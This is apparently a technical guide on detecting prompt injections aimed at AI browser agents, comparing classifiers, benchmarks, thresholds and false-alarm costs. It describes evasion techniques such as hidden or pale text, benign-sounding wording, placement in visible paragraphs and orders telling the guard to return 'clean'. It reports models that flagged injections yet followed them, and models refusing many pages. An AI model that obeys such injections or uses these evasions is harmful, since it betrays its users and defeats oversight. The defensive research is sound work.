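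Chen and colleagues estimate that running the classifier on a rented Nvidia H200 costs about $0.18 per 1,000 pages, so scanning 40 pages for a task costs less than one cent. The cheapest frontier model in their comparison costs about 100 times as much. The estimate covers only the GPU time used for scoring, so a company whose rented GPU sits idle half the time would pay about twice as much per page.

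### Classifying screenshots

The second BrowseSafe-Guard model uses only a screenshot of the page. A full-page screenshot can be very tall, and shrinking it to fit would make small text unreadable. The system therefore gives the model a 512 × 512 thumbnail of the whole page along with overlapping full-width strips, each 1,536 pixels high. As with text, the system uses the highest score. Classifying a screenshot takes about 181 milliseconds, roughly the same as classifying a page of HTML.

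*SnapGuard* (Du, Fang and colleagues, 2026) was designed to run without a GPU or a large model. It first measures how much the sharpness of edges varies across an image of the page. Normal pages vary a lot because they mix photos, text and empty space, while many attacked pages in the researchers' data were unusually smooth. Two clean examples scored around 17,000, and two attacked ones scored 457 and 2,672. Scores below 4,450 trigger the alarm.

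SnapGuard then extracts the text with optical character recognition, once from the original screenshot and once from a copy with the nearly white areas inverted, which can reveal pale text on a pale background. It searches the extracted text for requests for credentials, invitations to click and instructions for the agent to override its task.

SnapGuard takes 1.81 seconds per scan, almost all of it on character recognition, while a prompted GPT-4o takes 14.5 seconds. SnapGuard caught 66% of attacks on average, but only 13% of one type that subtly altered the image. Its false-positive rate averaged 9%, with 4% on images containing text and 14% on actual screenshots, which is the more relevant figure for a browser.

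The smoothness measure is also unreliable. In *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection*, Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) tested SnapGuard on new attack pages. Nearly all its alarms came from this measure, and plain borders around the screenshots were enough to trigger many of them. Their attacks also exploited the fact that a picture of a button doesn't show where the button leads, which limits any classifier that works only from screenshots.

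### Guards that read the task and reason about it

Whether an instruction is an attack can depend on what the user asked for. "Forward this invoice to accounts" is normal in an email the user has asked the agent to handle, but suspicious in a hotel review. The classifiers described so far take only the page as input. WebAgentGuard also takes the user's request, along with the page's text and a screenshot, and generates its reasoning before giving a verdict. If it flags an attack, the browser asks the user for approval and ends the task if the user refuses.

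Chen, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *WebAgentGuard*, trained versions with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters. GPT-5 generated web pages on 164 topics in 230 design styles, and the researchers inserted instructions at random positions in some of them. The guard first learned from 1,921 examples with reasoning written by GPT-5. It then went through reinforcement learning on 3,454 more. For each page, the guard wrote five answers. An answer earned a reward of 1 if it followed the required format and reached the right verdict, and 0 otherwise. Training then reinforced answers according to how far they beat the rest of their group:

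advantage = (reward − group mean) ÷ group standard deviation

This reinforcement learning method needs at least one success to learn from. When the researchers skipped the first stage, training on worked examples, the 8-billion-parameter model never produced the required format reliably. Its answers earned no reward, so none scored higher than the others in its group, and the model didn't improve. The worked examples produced most of the improvement. On VPI-Bench, a set of attacks using pop-ups, emails and messages, they raised the larger model's recall from 42% to 84%, and reinforcement learning added another 3 points.

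The larger guard caught 98% of injections with no false alarms on pages made the same way as its training data. That test was fairly easy, since the inserted instructions came from a general collection of requests to AI assistants and often had nothing to do with the page. On three outside sets of attacks, the guard caught between 88% and 94%.

The guard also worked well with real agents. Without it, fixed attacks from VPI-Bench succeeded in 84% to 97% of attacked tasks against an open-source agent running Gemini 2.0 Pro. The smaller guard cut this to between 0% and 1.8%, and the larger one cut it to zero. False alarms slightly reduced the share of harmless tasks that the agents completed, particularly in online shopping, where a task takes many dependent steps.

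With reasoning, a check took 2.15 seconds on the smaller guard and 3.24 seconds on the larger one. The agents in the study needed 5.4 to 7.7 seconds to choose an action, so both guards finished first. An agent that chooses an action in two seconds would have to wait for either guard.

A guard that reasons about a page can also fail in ways that a classifier that only outputs a score can't. In two failures that the researchers examined, the guard identified the injection, left it out of its later reasoning, and labelled the page clean. An attacker can also address the guard directly by ordering it to return a "clean" verdict. In most tests, adding this order made the injection easier to detect, because the order looked suspicious. But in one case, with the order at the end of the page, the larger guard's recall fell from 94% to 90%.

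*WARD* (Cao, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a later guard by some of the same researchers, adds attacks of this kind to its training. The researchers also placed injections in the HTML, the screenshot or both, so that the guard learned to check both views.

### Choosing and combining classifiers

The times below come from different studies, hardware and page lengths, so only the large differences mean much.

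| Kind of classifier | Time per check | Best use |
|---|---|---|
| Small text encoder | About 0.2 s on an ordinary processor | Agents with a narrow job, or a first scan on the user's device |
| Fine-tuned language model | 0.08 to 0.2 s at 0.8 billion parameters; under 1 s for BrowseSafe | Scanning every page |
| Screenshot classifier | About 0.2 s on a GPU; 1.8 s without one | Agents that navigate by screenshot |
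| Guard that reads the task | 2 to 3 s | Slower agents, where the verdict depends on the request |
| Prompted frontier model | About 2 to 36 s for 2025 models | Labelling training data and judging uncertain pages |

For a general-purpose browser, the sensible default is to run a small fine-tuned model on every page the agent reads and send borderline pages to a slower model. Zhang, Tenenholtz and colleagues propose this for BrowseSafe because their classifier struggled with some unfamiliar variations that frontier models handled better. The slower model's verdicts could also become training examples for the fast one. The paper gives no measurements of the combined system.

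If 5% of pages went to a frontier model at the prices above, the total cost would be modest, between about $1.13 and $9.21 per 1,000 pages depending on the model. Only that 5% would be delayed, and the browser could hold consequential actions until the model responded.

*Send a SCOUT First* (2026) uses a predictor to choose a classifier for each request before any of them runs. The options range from a rule-based scanner that takes less than a millisecond, through a small encoder that takes about 6 milliseconds, to a language model that takes around a second and is the most accurate, at about 93%. This can save time on easy cases, but it gives attackers a reason to make a page look easy.

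Sending uncertain pages to a slower model leaves a similar gap. If the fast classifier gives an injected page a confidently low score, the page never reaches the slower model.

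## Measuring how many injections the classifier catches

A classifier can look good in one test and nearly useless in another, as Prompt Guard 2 did. Anyone reading or producing a recall figure therefore needs to know where the test pages came from and what a classifier could get right without recognising an attack.

### Shortcuts that inflate a score

A classifier can score well on a test by recognising which dataset an example came from. Fomin (2026) measured this effect in *When Benchmarks Lie* by training simple classifiers on 18 public datasets of attacks and harmless text. Fomin compared their AUC, the chance that a classifier scores a random attack above a random harmless example, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. Classifiers built on Llama 3.1 8B had an AUC of 0.996 when the training and test examples came from the same datasets, but 0.912 when each dataset in turn was left out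 of training and used for testing. Across four models, the drop ranged from 0.08 to 0.165.

A separate classifier could identify which dataset an example came from 96.6% of the time. Eleven of the datasets contained only attacks or only harmless text, so knowing the dataset was often enough to tell whether an example was an attack.

Including a clean copy of each injected page in the test set removes much of this problem, as it does in training, because a classifier that reacts to the site or the layout will also flag the clean copy.

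A test also needs harmless text that resembles an attack. In 2026, Google scanned Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and found that many of the apparent injections were in research papers, educational posts and security articles. For *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026), Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues searched 1.2 billion web addresses and two catalogues of internet servers for about 4,000 known attack phrases. They reviewed the 31,206 matches and found that just under half were real injections.

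The test pages should be as long and messy as the ones the agent reads, and at least some of the attacks should come from live websites. Reporting results separately for each kind of difficulty also helps. *PIDS-Bench* (2026) has one set of examples with unfamiliar subject matter, such as medicine and law, and another with unfamiliar structure, such as a prompt wrapped in JSON. The unfamiliar structure mostly caused false alarms, which an average over both sets would hide.

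### Wording and placement on synthetic pages

Perplexity released its first benchmark, BrowseSafe-Bench, in November 2025. It has 14,719 synthetic pages, about half of which contain an attack. Zhang, Tenenholtz and colleagues took text that a browser agent had read on real websites, anonymised it and wrapped it in one of eight styles of HTML. They added harmless distractors to pages both with and without attacks. A language model wrote some of the attacks into the visible text so that they matched the page's subject and tone.

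These are some of the results on the 3,680 test pages:

| Model | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseSafe, fine-tuned | 97.8% | 84.1% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, with reasoning | 93.5% | 80.1% | 86.3% |
| GPT-5, medium reasoning | 93.0% | 79.2% | 85.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, without reasoning | 76.0% | 86.6% | 81.0% |
| Prompt Guard 2, larger version | 98.3% | 22.1% | 36.0% |

The smaller Prompt Guard 2 scored 35.0%. F1 is only useful alongside precision and recall. BrowseSafe has the best F1, but Haiku 4.5 caught more injections and raised many more false alarms. Since half the pages contain an attack, a rule that flagged every page would have an F1 of 67%, far above either version of Prompt Guard 2, even though it would be unusable in a browser.

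With the settings in the table, Sonnet 4.5 refused to classify 669 pages, or 18% of the test. Zhang and colleagues counted each refusal as a flag, so part of the model's recall may come from refusals.

Fine-tuning also gave BrowseSafe an advantage over the other models. Zhang and colleagues say that most of the models they tested would match or beat it after training on the same data. The table supports fine-tuning reasonably well, but is only weak evidence that this model is the best one to fine-tune.

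The breakdown by type of attack uses balanced accuracy, which is the average of recall and the share of clean pages that a model leaves alone. The average score across more than 20 models and settings was highest for attempts to extract the agent's hidden instructions, at 85%. Most other types scored between 80% and 84%. Attacks in languages other than English were hardest, at 76%, which suggests that many models rely on English phrases.

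Placement made a bigger difference. The models averaged about 92% balanced accuracy on injections in data attributes and hidden form fields, and 91% on those in HTML comments, but only about 75% on those in visible paragraphs. If the clean pages were the same for each placement, a 16-point gap in balanced accuracy means a 32-point gap in recall. The models scored even lower on injections in footers and table cells, but those results mean very little because they come from only 15 and 2 test pages, respectively.

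Wording had a similar effect. Average balanced accuracy was 85% for blunt commands, 78% for instructions phrased as business procedure and 75% for those disguised as ordinary notices. In the hotel case, a review that reads like a routine notice would probably be harder to catch than a hidden comment ordering the agent to change its task.

Distractors also lowered average balanced accuracy, from about 90% on pages without any to about 81% on pages with three. Adding more made little further difference. Only 44 test pages had no distractors, so the size of the drop is uncertain, but a test using only such pages would probably overstate the accuracy of most classifiers.

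### Attacks without an instruction

Some attacks on browser agents contain no instructions to the agent. An attacker can add a nearly invisible form field that leads the agent to enter the user's personal details, or alter a product photo so that the image-description software gives the agent a wrong description of it.

*WAInjectBench* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 detectors. Its 991 text samples containing attacks came from earlier research, and 390 of them had no explicit instruction. The 2,707 harmless text samples came from the same four categories as the attacks: comments and issue reports, emails and messages, image captions, and text from web interfaces. The benchmark also includes 2,022 images containing attacks and 948 clean ones.

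GPT-4o with a detection prompt was the best single detector for both text and images. Its recall varied enormously:

| Attack | Reading the text | Reading a screenshot |
|---|---|---|
| Forum posts and issue reports | 61% | 93% |
| Form fields with an explicit instruction | 92% | 78% |
| Form fields without one | 0% | Not tested |
| Pop-ups | 1% | 75% |
| Altered photos, caption with an explicit instruction | 40% | 0% for altered photos overall |
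| Altered photos, caption without one | 0% | 0% for altered photos overall |

Overall, GPT-4o caught 28% of the attacked text, and 46% of the text with an explicit instruction. It missed nearly all the pop-ups in text form, where extra wording obscured the instruction, but caught most of them in screenshots, where a pop-up is hard to overlook. GPT-4o is an old model and newer ones may do better, but the results vary so much between attacks that an average over several is a poor estimate of the detection rate for any one of them.

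It's debatable whether an injection classifier's recall should count attacks that contain no instruction. An action check is better suited to stopping the agent from typing a phone number into a form that doesn't need one. Even so, builders who measure recall only on attacks with explicit instructions should say so.

A small classifier trained on the forum-post attacks caught 90% of the held-out examples of that attack but none of the other kinds of attack.

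Small categories also make recall imprecise. For recall r measured on n attacked pages, the 95% margin of error is roughly

margin = 1.96 × √(r × (1 − r) ÷ n)

The 61% for forum posts comes from 84 examples, which gives a margin of about 10 points either way. With 1,000 examples it would be 3 points.

### Collecting injections from live websites

Researchers wrote the attacks in both of those benchmarks, but BrowseSafe++ (Chen et al., October 2026) takes most of its attacks from pages that a deployed browser agent had read over the previous year. Of its 38,675 pairs of attacked and clean pages, 32,187 contain injections found on live sites and 6,488 contain injections from the older benchmark.

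The researchers started with about 603,000 pages that the agent's own classifier had flagged. Each day they added as many as 3,000 pages that matched one of 25 text patterns, for a total of 1.15 million. After removing duplicates and masking personal information, they ran the six-vote check on the pages, with GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash as judges. About 5% of the pages (58,036) passed.

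Claude Haiku 4.5 then rewrote each page, replacing names, brands, addresses and other identifying details while keeping the layout and the facts the user's task depended on. Claude Sonnet 5 checked the result, and people inspected about a tenth of the pages. After building each pair, the researchers produced all four page views and checked that the injection appeared in every view of the attacked page. If it didn't, they moved it elsewhere on the page and tried again. A little over half of the pages that passed the vote remained after the final checks.

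This is a much better source of attacks than a researcher's imagination, but the selection still favours injections that models can recognise. An attack that both the deployed classifier and the text patterns missed could not enter the benchmark, and the vote removed any that the frontier models didn't recognise. GPT-5.5 also helped choose the attacks it was later tested on. Recall on BrowseSafe++ is therefore likely to be higher than recall on all the injections an agent encounters.

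Where the injections appear also depends on how they were collected. In Khodayari and colleagues' survey, about 70% of injections were in parts of the response that a browser never displays, such as headers, comments and metadata. In BrowseSafe++, only about 8% are in comments, hidden fields and similar places, while most are in paragraphs, user posts and shared documents.

The difference arises partly because Khodayari and colleagues searched public websites, where site owners had planted most of the injections, often to disrupt or identify AI crawlers. A browser agent also reads mail and private documents. But the requirement that an injection appear in every view, including the screenshot, must also have favoured visible text. BrowseSafe++ is a reasonable test for injections in reviews and emails, but a weaker one for those in hidden markup.

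In 24.4% of the pairs, the injection is in a different language from the page, usually English on a page in another language. Removing the injection to make the clean twin also removes the foreign text, so a classifier could label both pages correctly just by learning to flag foreign text. A stricter control would replace the injection with a harmless passage of the same length and language.

### Scores on BrowseSafe++

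Chen and colleagues tested their own BrowseSafe-Guard and sixteen other models on 9,175 of the pairs. The other models, nearly all of them general-purpose, used a written detection policy. This table gives F1 for some of them, along with recall on HTML, calculated from the published scores.

| Model | F1, HTML | F1, Markdown | F1, accessibility tree | Recall, HTML |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseSafe-Guard | 98.3% | 93.3% | 93.0% | 98% |
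| GPT-6 Astra | 91.6% | 91.3% | 91.6% | 97% |
| GPT-5.5 | 89.3% | 89.0% | 89.7% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.9% | 90.1% | 90.7% | 98% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 88.2% | 89.5% | 87.4% | 99% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 86.5% | 84.9% | 84.4% | 80% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 19.8% | 26.2% | 23.4% | 11% |

Several frontier models catch about as many injections as BrowseSafe-Guard, and their F1 is lower mostly because they flag more clean pages. Opus 5.5 is an exception, rarely flagging clean pages but missing about a fifth of the attacks. For a model that refuses often, F1 also depends on how refusals are counted. Claude Fable 5.1's F1 on HTML is 90.4% if the pages it refused are left out, and 86.6% if each refusal counts as a flag.

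BrowseSafe-Guard's lead is much weaker evidence than it appears, because Perplexity's researchers and their academic colleagues built both the benchmark and the detector, and they used pairs from the same collection to train the detector and set its thresholds. The other models got only the written policy. The result shows that a small model can learn this collection very well, but it doesn't show how the model would do on attacks someone else gathered.

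Repeated wording could inflate the score further. Khodayari and colleagues found that 54 templates accounted for 95% of the injections in their survey. If the same templates appear in both the training and test pages, a classifier can score well by memorising them. BrowseSafe++ looks more varied, with over 30,000 distinct injection texts from live sites, but distinct texts can still share a template.

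The HTML result is a little suspicious too. BrowseSafe-Guard's F1 is five points higher on HTML than on Markdown, although both contain the whole injection. GPT-6 Astra's F1 is almost the same on both, so the trained classifier has evidently learned something from the markup. It might have learned useful context, such as whether a passage is in a comment box, or traces of how the researchers inserted the injections, which a real attacker's page wouldn't have.

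A more convincing test would use websites and templates kept entirely out of training, along with pages from an unrelated collection. The benchmark records when each live injection was seen, so a builder could also train on earlier ones and test on later ones.

### Different page views catch different attacks

The page view can change which model looks best. GPT-5.5 beats Gemini 3.1 Pro on HTML but loses to it on Markdown and the accessibility tree. About one in ten pairs of detectors switches order between the HTML and Markdown rankings. A builder should therefore choose a classifier based on its results for the view that the agent will read.

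A model also misses different attacks in different text views, so counting a flag in any of the three views raised GPT-OSS 20B's recall from 73.70% to 87.68%. Of the attacks it caught, it flagged nearly a fifth in only one view. The same method raised DeepSeek V3.1's recall by about 9 points.

These gains are smaller than three independent checks would give. If GPT-OSS's misses in each view were independent of its misses in the others, it would have missed about 3% of attacks in all three. It missed 12%, which means many of the attacks are hard for it in any view. A model that already catches 98% of attacks has much less to gain from extra views.

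### Detecting an injection and resisting it

Models often follow injections that they flag in a separate test. Chen and colleagues compared how fifteen models classified injections with how they responded to them during tasks. The classification run used the Markdown version of each page. The task run gave the model tools for opening URLs, sending email, submitting forms and saving notes, and GPT-5.4 judged whether the model had followed the injection.

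The models followed an injection in 11,035 cases. In 8,182 of these (74.15%), the same model had flagged the page in the classification run.

The models' published scores imply that, on average, they flag about 78% of attacked pages in Markdown. They therefore flagged the injections they followed almost as often (74%) as injections overall, which suggests that being able to recognise an attack gave them little protection. The comparison is rough, because models that follow many injections count for more in the 74% than in the 78%.

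The differences between models are more useful to a builder. GPT-5.5 and Sonnet 5 had nearly the same recall, flagging 97% to 98% of the attacked Markdown pages, but GPT-5.5 flagged and then followed the injection on 2% of pages, while Sonnet 5 did so on 20%. The rate was 16% for Opus 5.5 and 1.6% for GPT-6 Astra.

The agent had instructions to complete every step without pausing for confirmation, which probably made it more likely to obey injections. The judge also counted partial compliance as "followed", such as adopting an answer format that the injection demanded, so the attacker didn't always get what they wanted in those cases. These rates therefore don't measure how often attacks would succeed against a finished browser with its other defences switched on.

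Even with a high detection score, the agent itself still needs testing, and its model still needs a separate classifier. In the classification run, the model only has to classify the page, and its verdict can block it. The task run is harder because the same model has to detect the attack while working on something else, and then resist it unaided.

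## Setting the threshold and limiting false alarms on legitimate pages

Nearly every page an agent reads contains no injection, so users see a classifier's false alarms far more often than its correct detections. Developers can reduce false alarms by raising the threshold, but the classifier will then miss more real injections. The right threshold depends mostly on how rare injections are and on what the browser does with a flagged page.

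### Clean pages that resemble attacks

Ordinary pages are full of instructions. Chen and colleagues list button labels, navigation and help text as legitimate instructions that a classifier must distinguish from attacks. In the Lisbon hotel task, a line telling guests to phone reception if they expect to be late is another example.

In *AlignSentinel*, Jia, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue that many detectors treat any instruction in outside content as malicious. In their example, a writing assistant calls a grammar checker, whose advice to simplify long sentences is an instruction but helps with the user's task. They therefore trained a classifier with three classes: instructions that conflict with the user's task, instructions that fit it, and no instructions.

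The classifier uses a language model's attention values, which measure how strongly the model connects each word of the content with each word of the user's request. Conflicting instructions tend to have weaker connections to the request. The three-class version also caught conflicting instructions better than a two-class version. But GPT-4o wrote the test data, and the method needs access to a model's internals, so a browser built on someone else's closed model would have to run a second, open model.

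Articles about prompt injection can trigger false alarms because they often quote real attacks word for word. A classifier that scores short windows of text may score the quoted attack without the article around it. In its scan of Common Crawl, Google used Gemini to check whether suspicious text was part of the document's narrative or looked out of place, and people then reviewed the results.

Some sites also address AI agents directly for good reasons. Mozilla.ai's documentation page for the classifier *PIGuard* tells agents that they can search the documentation through an MCP server, a standard way for models to call outside tools. This helps agents, but it closely resembles the "tool-availability lure", the third most common type of attack in BrowseSafe++. Google also found site owners asking AI systems to add relevant context to their summaries. It counted these requests as benign, but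 noted that a similar request could easily add misinformation or send readers to another site.

Builders need a written policy on such notices before they measure false alarms. Otherwise, one reviewer may label a notice clean and another an injection, and the false-positive rate will depend on who did the labelling.

Some classifiers even flag text that contains no instructions. Liu replayed the correct tool calls for 97 tasks from AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, travel, banking and chat tasks, with no attacks present. The classifier PIGuard scored a message confirming a password change at 1.00. PIGuard flagged 29.5% of the tool outputs, and a system that stopped at the first flag would have stopped 59.8% of the tasks.

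A classifier can raise few false alarms on ordinary prose but many on the text an agent reads. ProtectAI v2, another small classifier, flagged 0.5% of passages from educational web pages but 30.1% of AgentDojo's tool outputs. Formatting was part of the cause. When Liu stripped the markup from GitHub project descriptions, PIGuard's false-positive rate on them fell from 24.6% to 5.6%. A builder should therefore measure false alarms on pages in the exact form the classifier will scan.

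### Trigger words and the NotInject test

A single word can also cause a false alarm. If "ignore" appears in the training data mostly in attacks, a classifier may flag a programmer who asks whether it's safe to ignore a warning. Li and Liu (2024) called this over-defence in *InjecGuard* and built a test for it, NotInject, along with a classifier that was less prone to it. The work appeared at ACL 2025 as *PIGuard* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025), which is also the classifier's new name.

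To find trigger words, Li and Liu compared how common each word was in collections of attacks and ordinary requests. GPT-4o-mini and three people with security expertise removed irrelevant words, which left 113. GPT-4o-mini then wrote 339 harmless sentences, each containing one, two or three of these words, and people checked the results.

Every sentence in NotInject is harmless, so any flag is a false alarm. Meta's original Prompt Guard flagged 99% of the sentences, ProtectAI v2 flagged 43% and GPT-4o flagged 13%. Llama Guard 3 flagged 0.3%, but it caught just 28% of real attacks in a separate test. A classifier that never flagged anything would get a perfect score on NotInject, so a NotInject score is only useful alongside recall.

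To reduce false alarms, Li and Liu first give a trained classifier every entry in its vocabulary, one at a time. No single word or word fragment is an attack, so any entry the classifier flags reveals a bias. They then have GPT-4o-mini write 1,000 harmless sentences using the flagged entries, and retrain the classifier from scratch with these sentences added to the training data.

This cut false alarms on NotInject from 36% to 13%, while recall on real attacks rose slightly, from 76% to 77%. Retraining from scratch was important, because the existing classifier still flagged 32% after further training on the new sentences. A standard method for reducing such biases did about as well on NotInject but lowered recall to 66%.

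Several newer models do well on this test. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports no false alarms for ShieldGemma or LLaDA-Guard, while Granite's rate rose from 1.77% with one trigger word to 10.62% with three. Each level has only 113 sentences, so Granite went from 2 false alarms to 12. These models are general safety filters, and a low false-alarm rate here doesn't show that they catch injections.

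NotInject is an easy first test, but it can't replace testing on web pages. Its sentences are much shorter than a page, and Mozilla.ai's documentation describes PIGuard's expected input as a user's prompt. PIGuard's results in AgentDojo show that a classifier can lose much of its bias towards trigger words and still flag harmless text in an unfamiliar format.

### False-positive rates on BrowseSafe++

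BrowseSafe++ gives a better idea of what would happen in a browser. These are the FPRs of some of the models on its 9,175 clean test pages:

| Model | HTML | Markdown | Accessibility tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseSafe-Guard, default threshold | 1.35% | 7.40% | 5.77% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.03% | 3.77% | 4.84% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 14.32% | 15.10% | 13.82% |
| GPT-5.5 | 20.99% | 21.21% | 19.13% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 22.71% | 19.18% | 17.50% |
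| Claude Sonnet 5 | 25.32% | 20.98% | 27.64% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, refusals left out | 6.53% | 8.46% | 8.77% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, refusals counted as flags | 23.57% | 20.41% | 23.88% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 66.92% | 68.66% | 71.10% |

The general-purpose models produced these rates despite instructions to prefer "safe" unless malicious intent was clear. GPT-6 Astra has the highest F1 of these models but raises three to four times as many false alarms as Opus 5.5, which has a lower F1 because it misses more attacks.

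Fable 5.1 has two rows because of its refusals. On HTML, counting its refusals of 18.23% of the clean pages as false alarms gives a total FPR of

0.1823 + (1 − 0.1823) × 0.0653 ≈ 23.6%

Letting refused pages through would avoid those false alarms, but an attacker could then try to write pages the model would refuse. Sending refused pages to a different classifier is better.

Opus 5.5's rates also look a little better than they would be in a browser, since they exclude the 4% to 5% of pages for which the model gave no valid answer, mostly because it refused. If the browser treated those refusals as flags, the FPR would probably be higher.

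The clean pages are rewritten copies of pages that contained an injection, so they aren't a random sample of the web. The researchers kept a copy only if it was judged benign in every view. That check probably removed many articles that quote attacks, so these rates may be a poor guide to false alarms on security blogs.

### Choosing a threshold when attacks are rare

The thresholds of BrowseSafe-Guard show how much difference one setting can make. Chen and colleagues chose a default threshold for each page view and a stricter one meant to keep false alarms low. On Markdown, the default gives an F1 of 93.26% and an FPR of 7.40%, while the strict setting gives 90.58% and 0.88%. The test has equal numbers of attacked and clean pages, so recall can be calculated from the other two figures:

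recall = F1 × (1 + FPR) ÷ (2 − F1)

This gives recall of about 94% at the default setting and 84% at the strict one. If half of all web pages contained injections, the default would be the better choice, as its F1 suggests.

Real injections are much rarer than that, though nobody has published a reliable rate for the pages that agents read. Khodayari and colleagues' survey of the public web found injections on fewer than one in 75,000 pages, but it searched only for known phrases and didn't include email. The example below assumes that one page in 10,000 is injected and that the benchmark's recall and FPR hold for ordinary pages. The last row also assumes that errors on different pages are independent.

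| Per million pages, 100 of them injected | Default threshold | Strict threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks caught | 94 | 84 |
| False alarms | About 74,000 | About 8,800 |
| Share of flags that are real | About 1 in 790 | About 1 in 106 |
| Chance of at least one false alarm in a task with 20 clean pages | 79% | 16% |

The last row is calculated as 1 − (1 − FPR)²⁰. At the default setting, about four out of five harmless 20-page tasks would trigger at least one false alarm.

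The default setting catches ten more attacks than the strict one but raises about 65,000 more false alarms, or 6,500 for each extra attack caught. That's far too many if every flag blocks a page, but it could be acceptable if a flag only adds a warning that the user never sees.

Even at the strict setting, more than 99% of flags are false alarms. For half of the flags to be correct, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.0084%, or one clean page in 12,000. Demonstrating a rate that low would take roughly 36,000 clean pages with no false alarms, about four times as many as in the benchmark's test set.

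The result depends heavily on the assumed share of injected pages. If one page in 100 contained an injection, perhaps because an attacker was flooding an inbox, about half of the strict setting's flags would be correct. A builder can therefore justify a lower threshold for sources that attract more attacks, such as mail from unknown senders.

The assumption that errors are independent probably overstates how many tasks trigger a false alarm, because a classifier that wrongly flags one page of a site is likely to flag others like it. Liu's results are consistent with this. The AgentDojo tasks averaged 3.5 tool outputs each, so PIGuard's false positive rate of 29.5% would stop about 70% of them if errors were independent. It actually stopped 60%, although differences in task length explain some of the gap.

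By the same arithmetic, Opus 5.5 looks like the better frontier model for a browser, even though it catches about 77% of attacks on Markdown and GPT-6 Astra catches about 97%. Per million pages, GPT-6 Astra would catch about 20 more attacks but raise roughly 151,000 false alarms, compared with 38,000 for Opus 5.5. GPT-6 Astra has a higher F1, but on a test in which half the pages contain an attack, so the score is a poor guide to which model would work better in a browser.

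The choice of threshold also depends on whether the classifier reads a page's HTML or its accessibility tree. On HTML, the strict setting lowers BrowseSafe-Guard's FPR from 1.35% to 0.83% and reduces recall by less than one percentage point, so there is little reason to use the default. On the accessibility tree, the strict setting lowers the FPR from 5.77% to 1.24%, but recall drops from about 92% to 83%.

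Raising the threshold can also make a classifier miss nearly every attack if the classifier doesn't suit its input. At its default threshold, PIGuard caught nearly three-quarters of the injected outputs in AgentDojo and wrongly flagged 20% of the clean ones. With the threshold raised to bring the FPR down to 1%, it caught only 2.1% of the injected outputs. Removing field names from the data cut the default FPR to 6.7%, but PIGuard still caught only 3% at a 1% FPR, so no threshold would have made it useful on this data.

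Builders should choose the threshold using one set of pages and report results on another, as Chen and colleagues did. Liu chose the 1% thresholds on the same clean outputs used for testing, which slightly favours the classifiers.

### What false alarms do to tasks

Chen and colleagues measured the effect of BrowseSafe-Guard on an agent running Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. The classifier scanned each Markdown page before the agent read it, and the system replaced any flagged page with a notice. On 1,024 tasks without injections, the classifier flagged 6.93% of the pages. The agent completed 97.85% of the tasks without the classifier and 91.21% with it, a difference of 68 tasks.

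The drop in completed tasks (6.64 points) is nearly as large as the share of pages flagged, so almost every false alarm seems to have stopped the agent from completing a task. This is probably because each task depended on one page and the agent had nowhere else to look. An agent comparing hotels could try another booking site if one were flagged, but longer tasks also involve more pages that the classifier might wrongly flag.

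Some evidence also comes from real browsing. A deployed agent's classifier had flagged about 603,000 of the 1.15 million candidate pages for BrowseSafe++, and the rest matched suspicious text patterns. The six-vote check confirmed injections in only 58,036 of the 1.15 million.

Even if all 58,036 confirmed pages were among the 603,000 flagged, only about 9.6% of the flags would be correct. The flagged count includes duplicates, however, while the confirmed count excludes them. If all 59,358 of the removed duplicates had been flagged pages, the share would be 10.7%. So at most about one flag in ten was a confirmed injection, and the true share is probably lower because some of the confirmed pages must have come from the text patterns.

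The six-vote check may also have rejected some real attacks, which would make the deployed classifier look worse than it was. The classifier's FPR is unknown because nobody has published the total number of pages the agent read. If one page in 10,000 contained an injection and the classifier caught 90% of them, one real flag in ten would mean an FPR of about 0.08%. That is much lower than any rate in the table above, so either the deployed classifier was more selective or the agent encountered injections more often than the worked example assumes.

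### Reducing the cost of a false alarm

A second check can remove many false alarms while missing fewer attacks than a higher threshold would. In Claude Code, the second stage of the action check cut false blocks from 8.5% to 0.4%. Anthropic gives both stages the same input except for the final instruction, so most of the second stage's input is already cached, which limits the extra computation.

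If Anthropic's second check worked equally well on the pages that BrowseSafe-Guard flags at its default threshold, false alarms would fall from 74,000 to about 3,500. It would keep about 90 of the 94 attacks at the rate measured on synthetic data thefts, or about 84 at the rate measured on real cases of Claude overstepping. The strict threshold also catches 84 attacks, but with 8,800 false alarms. The estimates for the second check are only illustrative, because Anthropic measured its rates on programming actions, not web pages.

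The second check will help less if it makes the same mistakes as the first. Another model that reads only the page may wrongly flag the same security article. A check that also considers the user's request or the agent's proposed action is more likely to recognise the article as legitimate, but it must be trained or prompted to use that information. When Liu gave the user's request to a small classifier called Sheltron, its false-positive rate on simulated customer-service records rose from 4.4% to 69.7%. Sheltron's documentation doesn't describe this use, so the classifier may not have been trained for it.

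False alarms do much less harm when the classifier warns the model instead of blocking the page. A builder could warn at a moderate score and remove the page at a high one, using BrowseSafe-Guard's default and strict thresholds. Under the assumptions above, 79% of clean 20-page tasks would include a warning, but only 16% would lose a page. However, about ten in every 100 attacks would score between the two thresholds and still reach the model.

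Asking the user about every flag is a poor alternative, because attention fades as prompts accumulate. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment in which the company hired 1,053 testers and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The automatic check blocked 89% of the same commands.

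The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than usual. Still, at BrowseSafe-Guard's default threshold, a user who browsed only clean pages would see 50 false prompts after about 34 tasks of 20 pages each, compared with about 280 tasks at the strict setting.

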